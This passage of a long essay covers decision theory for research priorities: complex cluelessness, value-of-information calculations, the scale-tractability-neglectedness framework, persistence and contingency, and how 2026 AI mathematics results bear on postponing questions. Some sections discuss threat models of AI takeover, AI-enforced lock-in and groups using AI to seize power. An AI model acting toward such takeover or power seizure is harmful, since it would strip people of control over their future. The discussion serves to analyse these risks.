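One way to model complex cluelessness is to use a set of probability functions instead of one. Suppose a net is worth 1 unit to the child it saves, and its indirect effects are worth anywhere from −3 to +3 in expectation, depending on which function one uses. The total then ranges from −2 to +4, so giving the net is worthwhile on some functions and harmful on others. Greaves is not certain that this is the right model. An orthodox Bayesian would tell the donor to choose one probability function and act on it. Greaves also points out that choosing a job or having children can involve reasons that are just as hard to compare, yet most people manage to decide without feeling paralysed.

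A newer version relies on unawareness, the fact that many possible outcomes have never occurred to us in any detail. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, divides it into three premises:

1. To prefer action A to action B on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would rank A higher.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no reason to expect that A would rank higher, lower or equal.
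3. Our understanding is that coarse for every pair of actions.

Therefore, nobody has an impartial justification for preferring any action to any other. The reversals in Bostrom's ladders help support the third premise, since a long record of discoveries that turned good plans into bad ones suggests more are coming. The conclusion applies only to the sum of all consequences, so people could still have reason to be honest or compassionate.

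### Replies and remedies

Chappell (2026), in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, accepts that it can be extremely hard to tell what would be best, but denies that this makes reasonable judgement impossible. He is more confident that starting a nuclear war would be bad than that all three premises of the argument for cluelessness are true. A commenter asked why anyone should trust him over a twin who thinks the survivors of a nuclear war would build a more peaceful world. Chappell answered that a sceptic can ask the same kind of question about any belief, including the belief that the past is a guide to the future.

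He also suggests that actions with good visible effects are more likely than not to be good in the long run, which means that r in the earlier formula is below one half. That seems plausible for saving a life or preventing a war, but much less obvious for funding a new technology, where the visible benefits and the danger can have the same source.

Elliott Thornley won an essay competition on the subject with an argument that accepts imprecise probabilities. Suppose two probability functions represent someone's beliefs. Action A is worth 10 on the first and 0 on the second, B is worth 0 and 10, and C is worth 4 on both. Tossing a coin between A and B is worth 5 on either function, so everyone should prefer the coin toss to C. If people can identify real actions like C, at least some impartial preferences are justified. The competition drew 76 essays, but the judges withheld a further prize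 of up to $50,000 because no essay had significantly changed their minds (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so the judges' verdict is weak evidence that the argument is sound.

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, propose leaving out the effects that people are clueless about. A donor could then count a child saved by a bed net and ignore the size of the population in 500 years. They think this favours helping people in the near term over trying to shape the distant future. The main objection is that the method can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. The method also leads to very different practical advice from Chappell's. If people can make reasonable judgements about the long run, they have no reason to give up on trying to shape it.

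Bostrom ended his talk with some tentative remedies. People should avoid hasty action, especially action they can't undo, and invest in finding the considerations they have missed. If they are unsure which moral theory is true, they can imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and do what the delegates would agree on. They can give more weight to near-term goals while their long-term reasoning keeps changing direction. They can also try to make civilisation better at thinking about such matters, with more emphasis on using power well than on gaining it.

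These remedies make sense if the problem is that people keep discovering new reasons. They answer DiGiovanni's argument less well, because waiting and doing research also have unknown long-run effects. In step 5 of the nanotechnology ladder, for example, waiting would make things worse. Bostrom admits that a new crucial consideration could show that even the effort to improve civilisation's judgement is a mistake, though he still considers the effort a reasonable guess.

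The concept of a crucial consideration also leaves out how much work it would take to find an answer, when people would need it, and whether they could find it at all. Someone choosing a question to work on needs to know these things as well as how far the answer would change the plan. An answer to how to compare infinite amounts of value might overturn every plan a utilitarian has, but decades of work might not settle the question. The hiker can check the compass against the setting sun in a minute. Finding that the hut at the end of the trail is no longer standing could overturn the plan just as completely, but the hiker may have to walk there to find out.

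## How much it is worth to know an answer

The hiker could put a number on what it is worth to learn whether the hut is still standing. That number, the value of information, compares a choice made after hearing the answer with a choice made now. Van Rooij uses it to measure how useful a question is:

V(Q) = Σ P(q) × max EU(a, q) − max EU(a)

Q is the question, and q is one of its complete answers. P(q) is the probability that the decision-maker assigns to q before learning the answer. EU(a) is the expected value of an available action a given what the decision-maker knows now, and EU(a, q) is its expected value once they have learned that the answer is q. "Max" takes the highest expected value among the available actions, and Σ adds the results for all the answers.

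Suppose a company can either proceed with an AI project or delay it, and doesn't know whether current alignment methods will hold.

| | Methods hold (0.7) | Methods fail (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Delay | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Without the answer, the company should proceed, for an expected 70. With the answer, it would proceed if the methods hold and delay if they fail:

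0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88

The answer is therefore worth 88 − 70 = 18.

All 18 units come from the case where the methods fail, which has a probability of 0.3 and in which the answer saves the company 60 units. If the methods hold, the company does what it would have done anyway. Van Rooij shows that averaging the gains from changed choices always gives the same total as the formula. A question is therefore worth nothing if none of its answers would change the choice.

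The value also depends on how close the decision is. If the methods have a 0.95 chance of holding, the answer is worth only 3, because proceeding is almost certainly right. The value is highest, at 24, when the chance is 0.6 and the two options look equally good. At 0.5 it is 20, even though the company is most uncertain about the methods there.

Research rarely gives a certain answer. A safety test that is right 80% of the time would be worth 8.8 to this company, about half as much as certainty. A test that is right 60% of the time would be worth nothing, because proceeding would be the better choice whatever the result. After a failing result, the methods would still have a 61% chance of holding, which is just high enough to favor proceeding.

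### Large stakes, no value

A second question is whether the future holds ten times more value than people suppose. If it does, every payoff in the table is ten times larger, so proceeding is worth 700 and delaying 600. The stakes are far larger than those of the first question, since a "yes" adds 630 units to the expected value of proceeding. But knowing the answer is worth nothing, because the company should proceed either way.

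As with travel to other stars, the answer can still matter for a different choice. Suppose the company can pay for research that would show whether the methods hold, and the research costs 50 units however large the future is. The research is worth 18 units in the ordinary future and 180 in the large one. If the two are equally likely, it is worth 99 on average, so the company should pay. Learning that the future is ordinary would save the company 32 units, and there is an even chance of that, so knowing the size of the future is now worth 16 units. Claims about astronomical value may work like this in general. We often can't use them to decide which of two ways of shaping the future is better, but they can affect how much we should give up for either.

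Being useful is also different from being informative. In one of van Rooij's examples, John is secretly in love with Mary and is deciding whether to go to a party. There is an even chance that she will come, and an even chance that she would welcome his advances rather than turn him down.

| | Mary comes and would welcome him (¼) | Mary comes and would turn him down (¼) | Mary doesn't come (½) | Expected value |
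|---|---|---|---|---|
| John goes | 12 | 2 | 0 | 3.5 |
| John stays home | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 |

As things stand, John should stay home. If he learns that Mary would welcome him, going becomes worth 6 and staying is still worth 4, so he should go. But he knows no more than before about whether she will come, and that alone determines which choice will turn out better. Judged only by how much it reduces his uncertainty about which choice that is, the news is worthless, even though it improves his decision. Writers don't always distinguish these two measures. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) uses "value of information" to mean the expected drop in uncertainty about a forecast, which need not improve anyone's decision.

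### Questions that are useful only together

An engineer has two AI systems, A and B, and has lost the records of whether each one favours speed or accuracy. Each system is equally likely to favour either, independently of the other. Linking the systems is worth 100 if they favour the same thing and 0 otherwise. Running them separately is worth 100 if they differ and 0 otherwise.

| What the engineer learns | Expected value of the best choice | Worth of learning it |
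|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | – |
| What A favours | 50 | 0 |
| What B favours | 50 | 0 |
| Both | 100 | 50 |

Someone who rated the two questions separately would put both at the bottom of the list. But once the engineer knows what A favours, learning about B is worth 50. A low rating may therefore only mean that nobody has answered the other question yet.

Questions can also duplicate each other. Suppose an outside audit of the company's alignment methods would always reach the right verdict. Then answering either "Do the methods hold?" or "What would the audit find?" is worth 18, and answering both is still worth 18. For these two reasons, the values of individual questions don't add up to the value of answering the whole list.

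The engineer would do better to ask whether the two systems favour the same thing. That question has only two answers, but it is worth the full 50. Knowing about A alone or B alone doesn't answer it. The most useful question may be about how two items on a list relate, even if that question isn't on the list.

### Why a more detailed answer is never worth less

One half of Blackwell's theorem says that if every answer to one question also answers another, the first question is worth at least as much in every decision, as long as answers are free. This is because a person can ignore extra detail. Suppose a finer question splits "the methods fail" into two equally likely cases, one that engineers can repair and one they can't. The company could still delay in both cases, so the finer answer is worth at least 18.

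The finer answer is worth more only if the company has an option whose value depends on the difference. Suppose it can also attempt a repair, which yields 80 if the fault is repairable and 0 otherwise. If the company knows only that the methods fail, it should still delay, because attempting a repair has an expected value of 40, which is less than the value of delaying. With the finer answer, it can repair the fault when that is possible and delay when it isn't. This raises the expected result from 88 to 91, so the finer answer is worth 21 in total, 3 more than the coarser answer.

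I. J. Good proved in the 1960s that free evidence can't lower a rational person's expected utility. Frank Ramsey had proved a special case about four decades earlier, according to London and Mohseni's *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), which also lists the conditions for the result. One is that the person's choice must not change how likely the possible situations are. The result can also fail when other people react to the evidence, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971. Suppose two farmers know that one of their fields will flood, but not which. They can agree to share the loss. If a forecast first tells them both which field will flood, the farmer whose field is safe has no reason to agree, so both may prefer beforehand that there be no forecast. Similarly, news that one company's alignment methods work could lead a rival to rush ahead with worse ones.

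The formula also takes the payoffs as given, but some of the questions people call decisive are about what the payoffs should be. London and Mohseni prove a similar result for clarifying one's own values. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and at first see only two options, dividing it or fighting over it. On reflection, they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so one way of dividing the orange is better for both than they had thought. London and Mohseni prove that such reflection has positive expected value under broad conditions. One condition is that people don't expect reflection to make an option look better or worse on average. Another is that they think it might reveal versions of the option that differ in value. Reflection still takes time, which someone who has to act quickly must weigh against the expected benefit.

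If answers are free, no question is worth more than the master question, "What is the way things are?" In the company's original choice, a yes-or-no question about the methods is worth just as much, 18 units. Once repair is an option, the more detailed question is worth 3 units more than the yes-or-no question, and with other options, still more detail could be worth having.

The solution is to include the cost of getting the answer. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) does this for medical research by subtracting the cost of a study from the value of its data. If it costs 5 units to find out whether the methods hold and 10 to find out whether a failure is repairable as well, the simpler question is better, with a net value of 13 against 11. The master question is ruled out because nobody could afford to answer it. A claim that some question is the most valuable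 to work on therefore needs an estimate of what the work would cost.

### From the value of an answer to a research priority

The 18 units are what the company would gain if someone simply told it the answer. A research project offers only a chance of that. If the project raises the chance of an answer in time by 0.1, and the company has a 0.5 chance of acting on the answer, the project is worth:

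18 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.9

The second factor is how much the project raises the chance of an answer. It is zero if other researchers would find the answer by the same date anyway. A less important question can easily score higher. For example, a question worth only 3 units, with an extra 0.6 chance of an answer and a 0.9 chance that people act on it, scores 3 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.62. To compare projects of different sizes, we would also divide each score by the project's cost.

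This simple product can mislead if the third factor is averaged over good and bad news. All 18 units come from learning that the methods fail, so the third factor should be the chance that the company acts on bad news. Good news adds nothing, because the company would have proceeded without it. Suppose the company would act on bad news only 10% of the time and on good news 90% of the time. The project is then worth 18 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.18. Using the average of the two chances, weighted by how likely each answer is, would give 66% and a value of about 1.2, more than six times too high. The same mistake can make research that mostly reassures people who have already decided look much more influential than it is.

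The product also leaves out the value of partial answers, which makes the estimate too low, and the chance that the project gives a wrong answer, which makes it too high.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

People who choose between causes more often use a three-factor framework. The research funder Coefficient Giving created it, and the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours developed it further. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* calls the second factor "solvability", though "tractability" is also common.

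- *Scale* = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- *Tractability* = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- *Neglectedness* = % increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar

When we multiply the three, the middle terms cancel and leave the good done per extra person or dollar. For example, suppose solving a problem completely would be worth 1,000 units of good, so each percentage point is worth 10. Doubling the work on it would solve 10% of it, or 0.1 percentage points for each 1% increase in work. If 50 people work on it now, one more is a 2% increase, so the extra person does 10 × 0.1 × 2 = 2 units of good.

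The 18 units in the research calculation correspond to scale, and the extra 0.1 chance of an answer combines tractability with neglectedness. The framework has no separate term for the chance that people act on the answer. Most problems don't need one, because a problem like malaria doesn't count as solved while people are still catching it. But researchers can answer a question and have everyone ignore the result.

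The framework can mislead when people score a question's scale by the size of its subject. The question of whether the future is ten times more valuable would then get the highest possible score, although its answer is worth nothing to the company. 80,000 Hours defines scale as how good it would be to solve the problem, so the score for the company's choice should be zero.

Broad problems can also score too high. Lizka's *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a guide to rough estimates of importance, tractability and neglectedness, describes a "cause-stuffing pump". Suppose a project to vaccinate 100 people is redefined to include another 100,000 who are very hard to reach because they live in a war zone. The problem is now about 1,000 times as important and just as neglected. By a common rule of thumb, most problems differ in tractability by no more than a factor of 100, so anyone who relies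 on it will conclude that the project has become at least ten times better. Yet the next dollar vaccinates the same person as before. The master question gains its apparent importance in much the same way.

Another mistake is to measure the scale of one problem and the neglectedness of another. Lizka's example is work on improving how institutions make decisions. An analyst may count all the benefits of better decisions, but only the few people who describe their work as improving institutional decision-making. The field then looks far more neglected than it is, because many other people also help institutions make better decisions.

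The framework usually treats each percentage point of progress as equally valuable, but the engineer's two AI systems show how this can fail. Learning what one of them favours answers half of the questions but is worth nothing by itself. Learning what the other favours is then worth 50 units. Averaging over the two would credit the first answer with 25.

The framework also helps decide where the next person should go, not how many people a problem needs. *In some cases if a problem is harder humanity should invest* describes two people who disagree about how hard it is to prevent some risk. The one who thinks it is easier puts the good done by each extra person ten times higher. The other may think humanity should invest about 10,000 times as much in total, because a few more people won't be enough. A problem can therefore score low on tractability and still need an enormous effort.

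80,000 Hours adds scores on a logarithmic scale, where two points mean a factor of ten, and treats a gap of three points or less as a close call. So one problem can look about 30 times better than another without clearly being better. This caution seems right for estimates that multiply several guesses, and it also applies to the 0.9.

### When the probabilities are unstable

A critic can object that the company's 0.7 is made up, and that anyone who prefers 0.95 will value the answer at 3 instead of 18. The objection is stronger for the far future, where probabilities that aren't arbitrary are hard to find, as Kollin and colleagues point out.

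One reply is to calculate the value of information for every probability that the evidence allows, and see whether the conclusion changes. Iskandar does this for a choice between standard care and a treatment that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy. The evidence allows three readings of the treatment's effect, two of the patients' baseline risk and two of hospital mortality, which makes twelve combinations. Across these and all mixtures of them, perfect information is worth between £84 and £514 per patient. It would therefore be worth buying at £50 per patient under every assumption, at £250 under some, and at £800 under none. Which treatment is better also depends on the assumptions, so research can be clearly worth funding even when it is unclear which treatment to choose.

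The same method works for the company. If the chance that the methods hold could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, the answer is worth between 6 and 24 units, so research that costs 5 is worthwhile throughout the range and research that costs 30 never is. Testing only the two ends would give 20 and 6 and miss the peak of 24 at 0.6. Iskandar proves that the lowest value of perfect information always occurs at an extreme of the allowed set, while the highest may lie between the extremes. In the chemotherapy example, none of the twelve combinations gives more than £349 on its own.

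The payoffs can vary too. If delay is worth anywhere from 40 to 80, the range for the company's answer widens only slightly, to between 4 and 25.

The result also depends on how people choose when they have a range of probabilities. Van Rooy notes more generally that a question's measured usefulness depends crucially on the rule for making decisions. Suppose the engineer has no idea how likely the two AI systems are to match. For any single probability, learning whether they match is worth at most 50. But an engineer who judges each option by its worst case values both at 0, and the answer guarantees 100, so the answer is worth 100. Iskandar proves that under a cautious rule, an answer can be worth more than it would be for any single probability in the range. Here the excess disappears if the engineer can toss a coin to choose between the options, since that guarantees an expected 50 without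 the answer.

When people use ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers, even free information can do harm. *When Ignorance is Bliss* describes a case in which an observation makes people less certain whatever they observe. Suppose an inspector knows that 90% of AI models of a certain type are safe, and then learns that one of them has an unusual component. The inspector doesn't know how common the component is or how it relates to safety. If the inspector allows for every possible relation, the chance that this model is safe could now be anything from 0 to 1. The same would be true if the component had been missing. The inspector would do better to ignore whether the component is there and keep the 90%. Iskandar shows that free information can't lower the worst-case expected value for someone who can commit in advance to a plan that ignores it.

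Checking a range helps only if the range is narrow enough. Suppose delay might have some effect on the distant future that nobody can estimate, so that its total value could be anything from −1,000 to 1,000. Near the bottom of that range the company should never delay, and near the top it should always delay, so learning whether the methods hold is worth nothing at either end. In between, it is worth up to 21, so whether to do research that costs even one unit depends entirely on what the company assumes delay is worth. If the company set aside the effect it can't estimate, as Kollin and colleagues suggest, delay would again be worth 60 and the answer 18, but these figures would leave out what could be the largest consequence of the choice.

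## Questions that must be answered early and questions that can wait

A consequence that lasts for centuries can matter more than a much larger one that is over in a decade. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, measure what an event adds to the world by multiplying three factors:

- *Significance*: the value that the resulting state of affairs adds per year.
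- *Persistence*: how many years it lasts.
- *Contingency*: the share of those years that would not have happened without the event.

If the state of affairs lasts T years in all, and the event accounts for ΔT of those years and ΔV of the value, then:

Significance × Persistence × Contingency = (ΔV/ΔT) × T × (ΔT/T) = ΔV

Suppose campaigners win a constitutional reform that adds 2 units of value a year for 1,000 years. Other people would have won it a century later, so the campaign is responsible for only the first 100 years. Its contingency is therefore 0.1, and it adds 2 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 200 units. An emergency programme that adds 50 units a year for 20 years, also with a contingency of 0.1, adds 50 × 20 × 0.1 = 100. The campaign does twice as much good, although the reform adds only 4% as much value each year as the programme.

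Significance is the average value over only the extra years that the event adds. In one of the framework's examples, a state of affairs is worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in four successive periods. Without the event it would exist only in the middle two, so the event adds 1 + 8 = 9 units. Persistence is 4, contingency is ½ and significance is 4.5, which multiply to 9. Using the average over all four periods, 3.75, would give 7.5 instead.

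Multiplying rough averages can produce a much larger error. Suppose a law is worth 1 unit a year. It might last 10 years, all of them thanks to its sponsors, or 1,000 years because it is so popular that parliament would have passed it without them. If the two cases are equally likely, the sponsors add either 10 units or nothing, which is 5 on average. But the average persistence is 505 years and the average contingency is 0.5, so multiplying them gives about 250 units. MacAskill and colleagues warn against this and instead divide the expected extra years by the expected total, which gives a contingency of about 0.01 and the correct answer of 5 units. This mistake is especially dangerous when thinking about the long run, because the changes that last longest may often be ones that somebody would have made anyway.

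### How an early choice could last

The effects of most past choices seem to have faded or got lost among later events. Some people expect the effects of any attempt to improve the far future to "wash out" in the same way, except for preventing extinction, because extinction is permanent. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill replies that other events this century could have effects that last about as long. He sets three conditions for such an event: history could easily have gone another way, the effect lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan, and it changes how good we should expect the future to be.

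Extinction is also less of a special case than it looks, because its contingency is below 1. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years that remain. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at around 50%. Together, these estimates imply a roughly one-in-four chance that this part of the universe stays empty. If the replacements would be as good as we are, preventing extinction is worth about 75% less than it would be if nothing could replace us.

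He also argues that past upheaval doesn't show that upheaval will continue, since a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. Rulers have lost control of the future because they died, because they couldn't choose the next generation's values, and because the institutions they left behind stopped serving their goals. Advanced AI could remove all these limits.

For example, a dominant government that wanted to preserve a constitution forever could train an AI to enforce it, give that AI command of the army and police robots, and store copies in many places. As the working AIs learned and changed, officials could reload the original to check whether those AIs were still loyal, as if the US Supreme Court could ask James Madison what he meant. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify what the other's military AIs would obey.

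Death would no longer limit a dictator either. If Stalin could have uploaded his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of himself. A ruler who can design the next generation doesn't need a secret police, because the citizens will want what the ruler wants. Even without a dictator, moral progress could stop once people can design new minds to share the morality of the day, if that progress depends on young people disagreeing with their elders. People could also edit their own minds, and a zealot might choose to keep his faith regardless of any evidence.

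Outside shocks may become rarer at the same time. Once people have invented nearly everything they can, no new weapon will upset the balance of power. A world government would have no rivals. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims them first could hold them indefinitely.

Rulers don't need all of this technology at the start. A government might secure its power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then use those 20 to secure 40 more, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Whether the government lasts forever depends on the risk of losing power at each stage. If the risk is always 10%, the government has about a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or more than 10,000 years, but it will eventually fall. If the risk halves at each stage, from 10% to 5% and so on, the chance that it never falls is about 81%.

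MacAskill isn't certain that any such event will happen. He estimates that the variance in how good the future might be will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

His case is much better for the first two conditions than for the third. An effect can last a million years even if no one can predict whether it will be good. Immortal rulers might preserve the prejudices of 2040, or they might learn from centuries of their own mistakes, which no mortal ruler can do. If the significance of an arrangement is equally likely to be +2 or −2 units a year, its expected value is zero however long it lasts. A global dictatorship is easier to judge, and Forethought's essay gives two reasons to expect it to be bad. People who seize that much power are more likely than most to be sadistic or narcissistic, and a dictator never has to listen to a good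 argument against his values.

Persistence still makes it more valuable to find out whether an effect will be good or bad. Suppose people can accept or refuse an arrangement that will last 1,000 years and is equally likely to bring a gain or a loss of 2 units a year. If they accept it blindly, they gain nothing on average. If they learn the answer first, they accept only the good version, which gives them 2,000 units half the time, or 1,000 on average. For an arrangement that lasts ten years, the same knowledge would be worth 10 units. The answer has this value only if they get it before they choose.

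### What an earlier answer is worth

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treats a discovery as moving information from a later time to an earlier one. Its value is only what people gain by having the information sooner. If someone else would have made the discovery a year later, the discoverer has given the world one extra year's use of it, however brilliant the work was.

Suppose research produces an answer in 2032 instead of 2040. If people must make an irreversible decision in 2035, they will have the answer in time only because of that research. The research makes no difference to a decision in 2045, because people would have had the answer by then anyway.

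Many cases fall in between. Finding a cure eight years sooner saves eight more years' worth of lives. People may also be able to postpone a decision. If the answer would improve the 2035 decision by 18 units, but waiting until 2040 to decide would lose only 6, the research is worth only 6, because people could have waited without it.

Usually nobody knows the date of the decision. If it is irreversible and can't wait, then:

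Value of the research = value of the answer × chance that the decision falls between the new date and the old date

If the decision is equally likely to come in any year from 2027 to 2046, the chance that it falls in the eight years from 2032 to 2039 is 40%. If AI would supply the answer at the start of 2034 without any human research, the research helps only with a decision in 2032 or 2033, and the chance drops to 10%. But AI may also bring the decision forward, and if the decision is equally likely to come in any year from 2027 to 2034, the chance rises to 25%. Faster AI can therefore make a question more or less urgent, depending on whether it speeds up the decision or the answer more.

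Bostrom thought mathematicians and philosophers had a reason to reconsider their work, because a superintelligence would answer the eternal questions much better than people can. He repeated a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, shows that the winner "was capable of accomplishing something important, and that he didn't". He suggested postponing some of the eternal questions and working on the more pressing problem of ensuring that humanity has competent successors to pass them on to. In a footnote he added that he didn't want everyone to stop, only some of the best minds, at the margin.

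A commenter on Häggström's *Superintelligence odds and ends V* (2014), a mathematician's blog post about this argument, objected that people rarely know when they will need a result. Google's early search engine relied on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, then about a century old. A fifty-year delay in the theorem's discovery would not have affected Google, but a two-hundred-year delay would have. Cryptographers first used Fermat's little theorem centuries after its discovery. Häggström replied that every way of choosing research faces this difficulty, since people have to set priorities without knowing the future. His reply seems right, but the objection still weakens the case for postponing any particular theorem.

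Häggström had a stranger objection of his own. Svante Linusson and Johan Wästlund announced a proof of Parisi's conjecture, a well-known mathematical problem, on the same day that Chandra Nair, Balaji Prabhakar and Mayank Sharma announced a different proof. Suppose that the teams worked independently, that a second proof adds nothing, and that without both teams the proof would have taken another ten years. Neither team made the proof arrive earlier, because the other would have delivered it that day. On Bostrom's measure, each paper is therefore worthless, yet together they are worth ten years. A hot dog and a bun can also be worth more together than apart, but each supplies only half the meal, whereas each of these papers contained the whole proof.

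The objection shows that we can't use the measure to divide credit afterwards. It matters less when we use the measure to choose what to work on, because researchers don't know beforehand whether a rival will succeed. If each team has an independent 50% chance of finding the proof, one team alone brings it forward by 5 years on average, and adding the second brings the total to 7.5. The second team can expect to add 2.5 years, and may reasonably decide to work on something else. But if both teams reason this way and quit, the world loses all 7.5 years, so they need a way to agree on who continues.

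Real teams are also seldom independent. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI used its best model to work on the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of open problems in mathematics, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. Here, each company's work helped determine when the other's results arrived.

### The 2026 results in mathematics as a test

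Twelve years after Bostrom recommended postponing such problems, AI began to solve them in bulk. AI produced some of the solutions alone, and people produced others with heavy help from it. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), this wave of solutions has no precedent in the history of science. The largest batch came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the average computing cost per result at $100 to $1,000.

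Bostrom's advice now looks good for someone who was deciding in 2014 whether to spend a career on one of these problems. A mathematician who solved one in 2022 brought the answer forward by four years, though most colleagues would probably have guessed decades.

One of the October results was superseded even sooner. OpenAI's model proved that the zeta function, whose zeros govern how the primes are distributed, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly ½, but until then nobody had ruled out zeros in any strip of fixed width. Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis 45 days later, which implies the October result. On Bostrom's measure, the value of the October proof was in knowing its result 45 days earlier, and Leech and colleagues judge that the result has no practical use.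 It makes some algorithms deterministic, but the randomized versions were already fast.

In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) likewise knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. But he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do all sorts of things with them, some of them practical. If he is right, the practical uses will come later, and how soon depends on how fast people or AIs can understand more than 700 papers.

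The test supports postponing a few problems more strongly than postponing all of them. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer reported that a favourite trick of his, and two recent papers that use it, appear in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. If Sauer and his colleagues had left such work to their successors, the AI would have had to find the trick itself. Perhaps it could have, but its success doesn't show that the earlier human work was unnecessary.

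According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), 28 Fields medallists warned in an open letter that AI companies could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. In 2014, Häggström considered a similar objection, that the value of mathematics lies in the process of discovery and that ordinary humans should do it. He rejected it because it came close to asking taxpayers to fund mathematics for the enjoyment of mathematicians. The medallists' point is harder to dismiss, because if later work depends on new techniques, getting an answer early without them may do very little to speed up that work.

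OpenAI posed 4,000 problems and released results on about 9% of them, so mathematicians who postponed work on one of the others may still be waiting. Success in mathematics also may not carry over to other subjects. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, as it did for the Riemann hypothesis, but no comparable check exists for answers in ethics. Whether people could trust an AI's philosophy is a separate question. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the kind of intelligence behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

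The wave also shows how badly people can misjudge when an answer would have come without AI. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one around 2035. By that estimate, Alpöge and Claude brought it forward by nine years. But Understanding AI reports that hours after their announcement, another mathematician announced a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Masullo says it is far from ready and has many problems. If he can repair it by 2028, Alpöge and Claude saved about two years. If forecasters can be wrong by nine years about a problem this famous, anyone counting on an answer from AI before a decision in 2035 should allow for a large error in either direction.

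Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, has taken Bostrom's advice almost literally. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that he received the medal in July 2026 and announced at the winners' press conference that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He hopes others will follow. The mathematical results support his move away from mathematics, since they show that much of it could wait, but they don't show whether he can make AI safer before people have to rely on it. That depends on how quickly safety research can progress, and on whether AI will soon be better than people at that research too.

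### Can everything except alignment wait?

If a misaligned superintelligence would make every other question moot, and an aligned one would answer them all, the same reasoning seems to imply that people should work on alignment now and leave everything else until later. MacAskill and Moorhouse respond to this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

In the earlier formula, work on anything else has a contingency of zero whether or not alignment succeeds. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept the argument for some kinds of work. For example, if AI is about to transform drug discovery, a chemist who searches for new drugs by hand can help only the patients who need them before that happens.

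Other questions could still matter after an AI takeover. As Forethought's essay points out, an AI that disempowered humanity would probably go on to build its own civilisation, which could be better or worse. A misaligned AI's values could therefore matter a great deal, although it is hard to see who could reliably influence them.

Most of MacAskill and Moorhouse's exceptions concern the other branch, in which alignment succeeds. Some problems arise before the AI that could solve them exists. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a government or a company. A later superintelligence would then be no help in restoring the old balance of power, because the group would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than an AI takeover, since a takeover is easier for AIs that have powerful humans helping them.

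People can sometimes postpone a problem. For example, countries could agree that nobody will send probes to settle other star systems for now, which would leave time to consult a superintelligence about how to share them out. Agreeing to wait is much easier than working out the right way to divide a galaxy, and it is the only part that must be settled before the first launch.

Governments also set precedents long before they know the consequences. They are already making rules for autonomous weapons, and in 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last important one had lasted nearly sixty years almost unchanged. But the fact that agreements can last so long can also be a reason to wait. If a superintelligence could help write a much better treaty in 2035, an early treaty that nobody can amend would be a serious mistake. MacAskill and Moorhouse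 suggest that early norms could be temporary, or take effect only once the space economy reaches, say, 1% of the size of Earth's.

Other work has to start early because people and institutions are slow. Countries can take years to negotiate a treaty, and having a superintelligent AI write the draft won't necessarily speed up the negotiations. Politicians and chief executives often serve for years, so those in office when superintelligence arrives may have taken their jobs well before anyone expected it. Voters and boards who want responsible people in charge then must choose them beforehand, and those people need time to learn about AI.

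Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that the United States and China agree in advance to share the benefits of superintelligence, whichever of them builds it first. They argue that a country would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them. The average amount is the same, so this is true only if each further share is worth less than the one before. Suppose the value of a share is its square root:

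| | Chance of winning | Value of competing for everything | Value of a guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker country | 20% | 0.20 | √0.2 ≈ 0.45 |
| Stronger country | 80% | 0.80 | √0.8 ≈ 0.89 |

Both countries do better by agreeing to share. But once the stronger country has won, keeping everything is worth 1 to it and sharing is worth 0.89, so it has no selfish reason to sign. The bargain also fails for a government that wants to spread its ideology through the universe and values the last galaxy as much as the first. It is also worth little if the winner can break it, which may be the biggest obstacle. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit making such promises credible is very hard, though they hope AI could help.

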